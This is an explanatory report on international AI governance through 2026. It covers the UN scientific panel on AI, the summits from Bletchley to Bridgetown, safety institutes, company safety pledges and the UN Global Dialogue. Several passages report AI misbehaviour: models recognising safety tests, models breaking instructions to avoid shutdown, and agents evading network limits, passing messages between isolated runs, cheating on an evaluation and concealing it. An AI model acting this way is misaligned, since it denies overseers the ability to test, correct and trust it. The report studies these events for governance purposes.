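The members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel first met in March 2026 and gathered in person for three days in Madrid in April. After that and more than 60 online meetings, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to jobs, human rights and child safety.

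The Panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It pointed to FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, on which the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. It also cited research finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled every four to seven months. The Panel cautioned that models may have memorised published answers, that many tests have become too easy, and that some models can detect when someone is testing them. The last problem is the most difficult for regulators, because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better in it than it does in use.

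The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory experiments, models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio adds that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Much of the report concerns unequal access to AI. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China held 15%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. AI works well in only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence to a patient. The Panel concluded that such systems were not ready for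 high-stakes use without adaptation and testing in the local language.

The members reported mixed evidence on jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The members suggested that the same technology could have different results under different institutions. They listed AI's overall effect on employment among the questions they could not yet answer, along with its effect on national productivity and how far it helps people make biological weapons.

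The report makes no formal recommendations, though the Panel came close when it called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option".

### The brief on AI agents

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded to the Hugging Face breach with its first thematic brief, summarised in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had found ways past the limits on their network access and had passed messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated from each other. They had also cheated on an evaluation and attempted to cover this up. No human had directed the individual steps.

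The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio, quoted by the United Nations, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

The members saw poor basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. They did not go so far as to predict a severe loss of control, and they gave no probability or date for one. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way, since it took place on real systems and did real damage, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do.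 The Panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

The brief offers possible models from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, among them incident reporting and independent scrutiny. It leaves the choice to governments.

### The meeting in Barbados

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown for 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) lists Panel members among the roughly 150 people expected, along with ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and planned only pledges and calls to action, with no negotiated text.

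The summit was to open discussion of Guterres's plan for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it was neither a treaty nor a regulation. To explain why it was needed, he cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six in total.

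The Panel published its second brief the day before the summit. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the members advised that countries did not need the most advanced models to benefit from AI. They could adapt open models to local needs, or build narrower systems for particular tasks, with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Data was the layer with the most potential for reuse and the least investment. This brief is closer to advice than the September one, and it responds to the February request by China and many developing countries for capacity-building.

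### The UN Panel and the Safety Report compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Commission from governments at the 2023 summit | Resolution of the UN General Assembly |
| Subject | General-purpose AI, its risks and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Final say on the text | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
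| Speed | Roughly yearly, with updates in between | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |
| Military AI | Outside its focus, but no UN resolution forbids it | Excluded |

The UN Panel has a stronger mandate than the Safety Report because every UN member helped create it, but the Safety Report has a narrower subject and can go into more technical detail. Neither needs a government's approval to publish, but both depend on governments for support. The UN Panel's secretariat works within existing UN resources and relies on voluntary contributions, which donors must disclose. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the first report with money or in-kind help.

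The Panel's funding has already caused trouble. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed AI companies the Panel assessed. These ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding, but they hurt a body whose main asset is its independence. Control of the secretariat also bears on that independence. Oweke writes that member states did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN's technology office and preferred to draw on several agencies. The July report names Gill, who heads that office, as coordinator. Other agencies supplied rapporteurs, and the editors answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

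The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel's July report cites the Safety Report for some of its central points, including the lack of independent testing, so a government should not count their agreement as two independent confirmations.

The UN Panel's exclusion of military AI covers more than weapons that choose their own targets. Its members also set aside the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. The Safety Report can examine how a general-purpose model might help someone build chemical or biological weapons, whether or not that person is a soldier. The boundary will be hard to keep for hacking too, since a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an army as to a criminal. The September brief already suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

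### Can a panel keep up?

A panel on the IPCC's timetable would be too slow to be useful for AI. If a report took six years, the models described in its first chapter would all be out of service before the last chapter was finished. Even the Panel's July report needed a supplement within twelve weeks, because the breach of Hugging Face came to light only after publication.

Short interim updates are the usual reply. Bengio's team issued its first "Key Update" to the Safety Report in October 2025, nine months after the full edition. In June 2026, EU members asked the UN Panel what it planned between annual reports and suggested briefs on subjects including cybersecurity, education and the labour market (*EU Statement*, 2026). The September brief shows that this can work, since the Panel's members assessed a complicated incident in about two months.

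However, faster publication means less checking. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the Panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" that it would update. The annual report was also rushed, as members had only three months to produce it. It describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous", and lists an OECD "general purpose AI partnership", which seems to be the Global Partnership on AI under the wrong name. These errors are harmless in themselves, but an IPCC review round is designed to catch such errors and would also catch more serious ones.

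A test score may be out of date by the time the report is printed, while the concentration of chips in two countries and the neglect of most languages change slowly. A panel could put slow-moving subjects through a full outside review and keep the briefs for sudden developments. The UN Panel has begun to do this. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel treats the July report as a basis for wider consultation, and its next annual report is due before the Global Dialogue of May 2027.

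### Evidence that companies hold

Climate scientists can draw on public weather stations and satellites, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is held by the companies that build it. The UN Panel acknowledged that developers largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel no power to make developers share more.

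The Panel reviews other people's evidence, and where a company is the only source, the Panel's forty reviewers cannot verify what the company left out. Gill was therefore too generous in calling the realities described in the July report "independently verified" when the United Nations launched it.

The September brief was a better case because the Panel could use disclosures from both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. But the incident was unusually public, and its victim was outside the company that caused it. The Panel might never learn of a failure that stayed inside one laboratory.

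Disclosure laws and outside evaluators with deeper access would help, and the Panel discussed both kinds of remedy in July, but others would have to provide them. Until they do, a panel can only state plainly which findings rely on a company's unverified claims.

### Does consensus weaken the text?

The IPCC's critics can point to 2014, when Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the text on his subject from the summary for policymakers. Each government had removed whatever might hurt it in climate negotiations. The full chapter remained, but far fewer people read it than the summary.

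The UN Panel avoids that problem by keeping governments out of the drafting. Its members need only "broad consensus", so nobody has to endorse every point. The results have been fairly blunt. They include the statement that no scientific guarantee exists against AI agents violating their instructions, which would probably have been left out if the US and Chinese governments had needed to approve the text.

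Experts can weaken a text even when diplomats have no part in writing it. The July report calls open models, which anyone can download and modify, a "critical pillar" of modern technology, then explains that nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. Both points are true, but a minister deciding whether to restrict such models would learn little about how to weigh them. The EU asked in June how the Panel would settle scientific disagreements and show them in its reports. It is better to publish the competing views with the evidence for each, as the members did with the American and Danish job figures, than to look for wording that offends nobody.

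Leaving governments out also has a drawback, because a government can ignore a finding it never approved. Support for the UN's role is also weaker than the vote of 117 to 2 suggests. In late November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. The United States and the European Union both objected. The draft appears to be the Russian one supporting the Panel and the Global Dialogue, described in РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The EU had praised the Panel in June, so it probably objected to this text and not to the Panel. In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate.

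## Summits of governments and AI companies

A scientific panel can warn governments about a danger, but since 2023 most promises to act on such warnings have come from summits, where ministers and the heads of AI companies meet for a few days. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the main series between November 2023 and February 2026. The UN and Barbados held a separate summit in November 2026.

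### How a summit produces results

The host government chooses the theme and the guests, and does most of the diplomacy. Before the first summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, appointed the technology investor Matt Clifford and the former security official Jonathan Black to negotiate for him. They had three months to bring governments and experts together, according to an announcement by Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site where the summit took place.

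Officials draft a summit's declaration and circulate it before the leaders arrive. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is one such draft, which the Council's staff sent to telecommunications officials before the New Delhi summit. It leaves the number of participating countries blank, but its opening line about sharing AI's benefits with humanity is the same as in the final text.

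Each government decides whether to sign the summit's joint statement. By that stage governments can seldom change much of the text, so one that dislikes a single paragraph has to accept the whole statement or not sign. Companies make their pledges in separate documents, usually after talks with the host. Neither the statement nor the pledges are legally enforceable. Another government offers to host the next summit and can choose a new theme.

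Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) worried about this freedom in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published a week before the Paris summit. They credited the early meetings with winning real commitments from governments and companies, but called the series "improvised" and wanted a more formal structure. They considered who should host, how often to meet, whom to invite, how to set the agenda and what sort of secretariat to have. The next two hosts showed why this mattered when each changed the summit's main topic.

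### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain wanted governments to agree on the dangers of frontier AI before those dangers became real. UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023) quotes Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, telling the General Assembly that countries would meet to understand AI, govern it and "contain its risks". The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *The AI Safety Summit* (2024) lists five objectives for the summit, including a continuing process for cooperation and safety measures for individual developers.

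A little over 100 delegates attended the summit, including then American vice-president Kamala Harris, a Chinese vice-minister of science, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Sunak had invited China despite objections from some members of his party. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, and no government at the meeting publicly refused. The declaration acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

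The companies' main promise was to let governments test new models before release. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress "limited, but meaningful" and noted that Sunak gave few details. China did not join the testing arrangement. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute early access to their models. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release, so both companies acted on the promise, though late and on terms they could largely set themselves.

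The governments also commissioned Yoshua Bengio's safety report at Bletchley.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. It was smaller than the first, and the leaders met by video. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration. Their ministers then met a wider group in person, and 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on the risks of frontier AI, according to EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an online reference page. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign, apparently without giving a public reason.

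Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The pledge had a broader group of signatories than any earlier one on frontier safety. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government had not signed the ministers' statement.

### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. More than 1,000 people attended. The programme covered openness, governance, work and culture, as ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco* had reported in advance. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI at the summit.

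EA Crux Project counts 58 countries, including China, that signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for almost opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, but the British government denied this.

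The summit did create Current AI, a foundation that funds public-interest AI projects. It started with $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and wanted poorer countries to have a larger share in the technology. It was the first summit of the series in a developing country, and tens of thousands of people attended over five days. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the declaration was due on a Friday but came out late on Saturday.

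India first announced 88 endorsements of the declaration, from 86 countries and two international organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91, probably because some governments joined late. The United States and China endorsed it. So did Britain, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), which names every G7 country as a supporter.

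The United States signed the declaration but still opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, by then director of the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight in his speech and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. This position was easy to reconcile with signing because the declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

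The companies made more specific pledges. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, Indian and foreign developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study AI's effect on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves badly.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

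### From catastrophic risk to investment

The first summit was a meeting of about 100 people on catastrophic risk, and Nolan reports that the one held a little over two years later often felt like a trade fair.

There was a good case for widening the agenda. Just before Bletchley, more than 100 civil society groups and experts complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting, and concentrated on speculative dangers. A meeting about models they can't build has limited appeal for countries with few chips and no large AI company. Some of the newer subjects also concern safety. Testing in more languages, for example, could catch errors like the Tigrinya mistranslation of "antibiotics". A wider programme also kept the United States involved after the quarrel in Paris.

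The investment is harder to credit to the summits. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. The two largest pledges were $110 billion over seven years from Reliance and $100 billion by 2035 from Adani, both Indian conglomerates. Much of that money will arrive after the minister's two years, and the companies might well have spent it without a summit.

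Critics objected mainly to the new agenda's displacement of other topics. After Paris, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked the next one to give more attention to security risks and the speed of progress. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in New Delhi discussed loss of control, national security and child safety "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. The institute's *AI Safety Summits* says these meetings matter because companies are racing each other to build systems that people can misuse, and governments need somewhere to deal with that together.

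The New Delhi summit still covered safety, but in a side event that ministers did not have to respond to. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the session, at which the organisers warned that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone was putting safeguards in place. Stuart Russell, who spoke there, was glad that companies had made any commitments at all and hoped these would lead to binding agreements between governments.

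The critics have the stronger argument because several other forums deal with development and investment, whereas in 2023 the summits were almost the only regular place where American and Chinese officials discussed catastrophic risk with the companies creating it. This does not mean that jobs or languages matter less. Five months after the New Delhi summit, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and governments took the matter to the UN rather than to a summit.

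The wider agenda brought out a concern about dependence on foreign suppliers that had received little attention at Bletchley. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told the New Delhi summit that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service at any moment. The argument suits Mensch's business, which sells an alternative to American models. Bengio, who sells no such alternative, also advised countries that distrust their suppliers to prepare a "Plan B".

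### The network of safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Britain and the United States set up the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit, and at the Seoul summit a group of governments agreed to connect theirs. The Fiji Times' *US to convene global AI safety summit in November* lists Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members of the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but not China.

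The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members had jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the score. This matters because if two governments get different results from the same model, a company can quote whichever it prefers, and neither government can rely on the other's approval. Later joint exercises covered more languages and then AI agents.

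In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As the network's new name indicates, its members still agree on how to measure models, but they don't have to agree on what to do about the results.

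The network's modest role probably helped it survive a change of government in Washington, but it also means the network cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Access to models before release still depends largely on the developer's willingness to grant it.

### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

Each signatory at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks and the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable. As a model approached the threshold, the company would add safeguards. If the safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

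Suppose a developer decides that none of its models may give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would test for that ability during training. If a model came close to having it, the developer might restrict who could use the model and protect its files against theft. If those measures failed, the promise would require the developer to stop. But the companies chose their own thresholds, so two firms could keep the same promise and accept quite different dangers.

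Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Britain invited developers to San Francisco in November 2024, in the same week as the institutes' meeting, to work out how to carry out the promises. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among them, while Mistral, IBM and Zhipu were not.

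Some companies published barely in time. Musk's company xAI released a draft as the Paris summit opened. It planned to publish a revised version within three months but did not do so until August.

Google had a framework in time, but critics accused it of breaking another part of the pledge, in which signatories promised to be open about their safety work and to explain what role outsiders, including governments, played in testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published its first safety document on the model, which gave few details. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling this a breach. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The parliamentarians had a fair point, because the public could already use the first release even though Google had labelled it "experimental".

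The promise to publish worked reasonably well. The largest Western developers wrote down rules that most of them had not had before Seoul, and outsiders can now compare those rules and complain when a company ignores them. The promise to stop is far harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

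### The Barbados summit, November 2026

The Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown returned to the subject of the Bletchley summit. António Guterres and Mia Mottley hosted more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a state that cannot understand or regulate an AI system cannot protect its people from it. Small states also seldom get a say in the rules that affect them. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she thought a laboratory should compensate a Barbadian bank if one of the laboratory's agents broke into it. She also wanted her government to hold a "kill switch" to shut off the laboratory's models in a crisis, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale".

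Mottley wanted a country to be able to cut off its supplier, the reverse of what Mensch had feared. Her switch would help if a system Barbados had bought began to misbehave. It would do little against an agent attacking from a computer abroad, and in that case the duty to pay would matter more. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power over a large AI company, so either demand would carry more weight if many states made it together. In a video message, Macron suggested something similar on a larger scale. He said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement signed by 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, before they could enter a market.

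The participants issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and manage AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's transport ministry took this as support for the appeal that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had launched in September, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

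The organisers thus joined two agendas that the earlier summits had treated as rivals. Computing power can serve both, since a country needs chips both to test AI models and to use them. But the pledge is still only an appeal, and the reports of the summit mention no sum of money for the pools.

### Guterres's one-year request

Guterres described the participants' call from Bridgetown as a request for states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks. He went further in his own speech, asking states to develop one "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

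The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry these out alone. Guterres also wanted states to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he took the request to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and said AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines.

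His deadline falls in November 2027, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026. UN members had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke, but he said he would advise that person to take up the issue. AFP's report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

States could agree on voluntary principles and a common vocabulary for testing within a year, since the Bletchley Declaration took about three months and the institutes' network has already done some of the technical work. The oversight Guterres requested is much less likely. He did not say who would carry it out, who would pay, or what would happen if a company refused to open its models, and the United States had rejected centralised oversight in New Delhi nine months earlier.

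## Assemblies open to every state and to citizens

The host of a summit chooses the guests, and most countries were not invited to the early summits. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, counted which countries had endorsed seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries had endorsed all of them, and 118 had endorsed none. This count became the main argument for a forum open to every state.

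### The 118 countries

The seven initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul declaration. The countries outside all seven were mostly poor. They included 48 of 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 52 in the UN's Western and Eastern European groups.

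The choice of initiatives partly explains why exactly seven countries had joined all seven. Only G7 members could sign the G7 statement, so an eighth country could never have qualified. The advisers also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which had much wider support. But the count of 118 countries that had joined none is more reliable, because joining any one of the seven initiatives was enough to keep a country out of it.

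The advisers thought this was unfair to people who live with AI but have no say in its rules. They also thought it was impractical, because rules that leave out most countries cannot prevent a race to the bottom or deal with cross-border incidents. They expected that as AI spread, fewer people would believe a small group of states could control it. That prediction has not come true for frontier AI, since the United States and China held about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters in 2025.

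### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

António Guterres had proposed the High-Level Advisory Body in 2020 and formed it in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity. They met in New York, Geneva and Singapore, held 18 detailed sessions with more than 500 experts, and received over 250 written submissions. Their final report, in September 2024, recommended seven things:

1. A scientific panel would report every year on what AI can do and what risks it carries.
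2. A policy dialogue would bring together governments, companies and civil society twice a year.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards. The main standards bodies had gone from 3 AI standards in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024 without agreeing on what "fairness" or "safety" meant.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres and share their computing power and data.
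5. A global fund would help countries that could not pay for these things themselves.
6. A data framework would set common principles for the data used to train AI, including where it comes from.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the rest.

The members stopped short of recommending an international AI agency.

The proposed dialogue would hold two meetings a year, one focused on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would compare their national rules, then hear from companies and civil society. They would discuss the scientific panel's reports, much as climate negotiators use the IPCC's. They could also volunteer information about AI incidents that their own agencies could not handle. If an AI agent hacked a small country's tax system, for example, that country could warn the others and ask how they would have responded.

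### What the negotiators weakened

UN members took up the first two recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They promised in the Compact to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the terms to later talks. Costa Rica and Spain led those talks, which began in January 2025 and ended with resolution 79/325 in August.

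The resolution gave the Dialogue less time than the advisers had wanted. It meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The UN General Assembly also left incident sharing off the Dialogue's list of subjects.

The biggest change concerned what the Dialogue would lead to. Negotiators first raised their ambitions and then lowered them twice, as the successive texts show:

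| Text | Intended result |
|---|---|
| Draft of 4 June 2025 | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Draft of 24 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review |
| Draft of 17 July | A declaration negotiated by governments, which others could endorse |
| Resolution of 26 August | "Common understandings" reached in consultations, as an input to the review |

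The early June draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) required little. The draft three weeks later required the most. Such a resolution would not have been legally binding, but every state would have had to vote on it or let it pass, and later negotiators could have quoted it. The July draft still required governments to negotiate a text. "Common understandings" need not take any particular form, and could be little more than a list of subjects that everyone considers important.

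It is not publicly clear who asked for the weaker wording. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls the proposed resolution a contentious point in the talks but names no country that opposed it. The United States later called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach by the UN, which makes it an obvious candidate but does not show that American diplomats requested the change.

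Negotiators expanded some parts of the text during June. At the start of the month, one of the six listed subjects was "capacity gaps". By late June, that item also covered access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, and the list had a new item on open-source software, data and models. These additions matter most to countries that use AI without building much of it, but the negotiators attached no budget to them. The UN has to staff the Dialogue from existing resources, and delegates from poor countries depend on voluntary donations for their travel.

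The Dialogue was formally launched on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual week of leaders' speeches, as IISD reported.

### The first session in Geneva

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. They had spent six months consulting governments and others, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

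This difference affected the whole meeting. A health ministry with no computer scientists of its own may reasonably worry more about getting a useful system than about whether the next frontier model can deceive its testers. It also needs trained staff to check whether the system it buys is safe, so the two priorities overlap more than they appear to in the ranking.

The chairs organised the discussion around four themes, each with its own plenary session:

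- AI's opportunities and its effects on society, the economy and culture
- the divide between countries that have AI infrastructure and skills and those that lack them
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and how different countries' rules can work together
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The UN Panel presented its preliminary report, and ministers spoke in a further plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues". According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the session drew delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers, more than 3,000 participants and more than 1,000 organisations outside government. Other accounts range from 2,200 participants to more than 4,200. In 2024 only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives in the advisers' count. More than half of the 163 delegations must therefore have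 come from countries that had joined none, so the Dialogue achieved the attendance its supporters had promised.

At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. According to a United Nations transcript of the safety session, he also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. The delegates had no text before them in which to accept or reject any of these proposals.

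The United States took part only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

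### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They described four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's technology office, sets out:

1. AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it, and access alone is not enough.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, internet connections, computing power, data and skills still affect which countries benefit, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
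3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

The two ambassadors wrote the summary themselves, so no delegation had to sign it. This let them avoid a dispute over wording and finish within about two months, but it also means a government can ignore any of the four points without breaking a commitment. The ambassadors acknowledged that states still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what a negotiation would have to settle.

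The agreement on human rights looks particularly thin. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the statements that delegations had submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the Turkish and Japanese statements did not mention human rights either. Countries can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, and all of these countries had let resolution 79/325 pass with human rights on its list. Still, a government that cared strongly about human rights would probably have mentioned them. Japan's omission also makes it hard to treat this as a simple division between rich and poor countries.

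The three scholars also found little in the statements about where states should deal with threats to peace and security. They thought the Dialogue could produce commitments on only one recurring theme, universal access to AI together with the ability to govern it. I would add child protection, because few governments want to argue against it and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies it as a recurring theme.

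### Complaints about the session

In January the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, had warned the organisers not to let the session become two days of scripted national statements. The themed plenaries partly avoided this. But at a private discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants said the Geneva talks had stayed abstract, while others saw them as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance.

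Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting held straight after the session, where people from universities, companies and campaign groups raised more specific complaints. They wanted to know how the organisers had set the agenda and used the written submissions. They worried that affected communities had been included only symbolically, and wanted more attention to neglected languages, AI's environmental harms and the lack of money in poorer countries.

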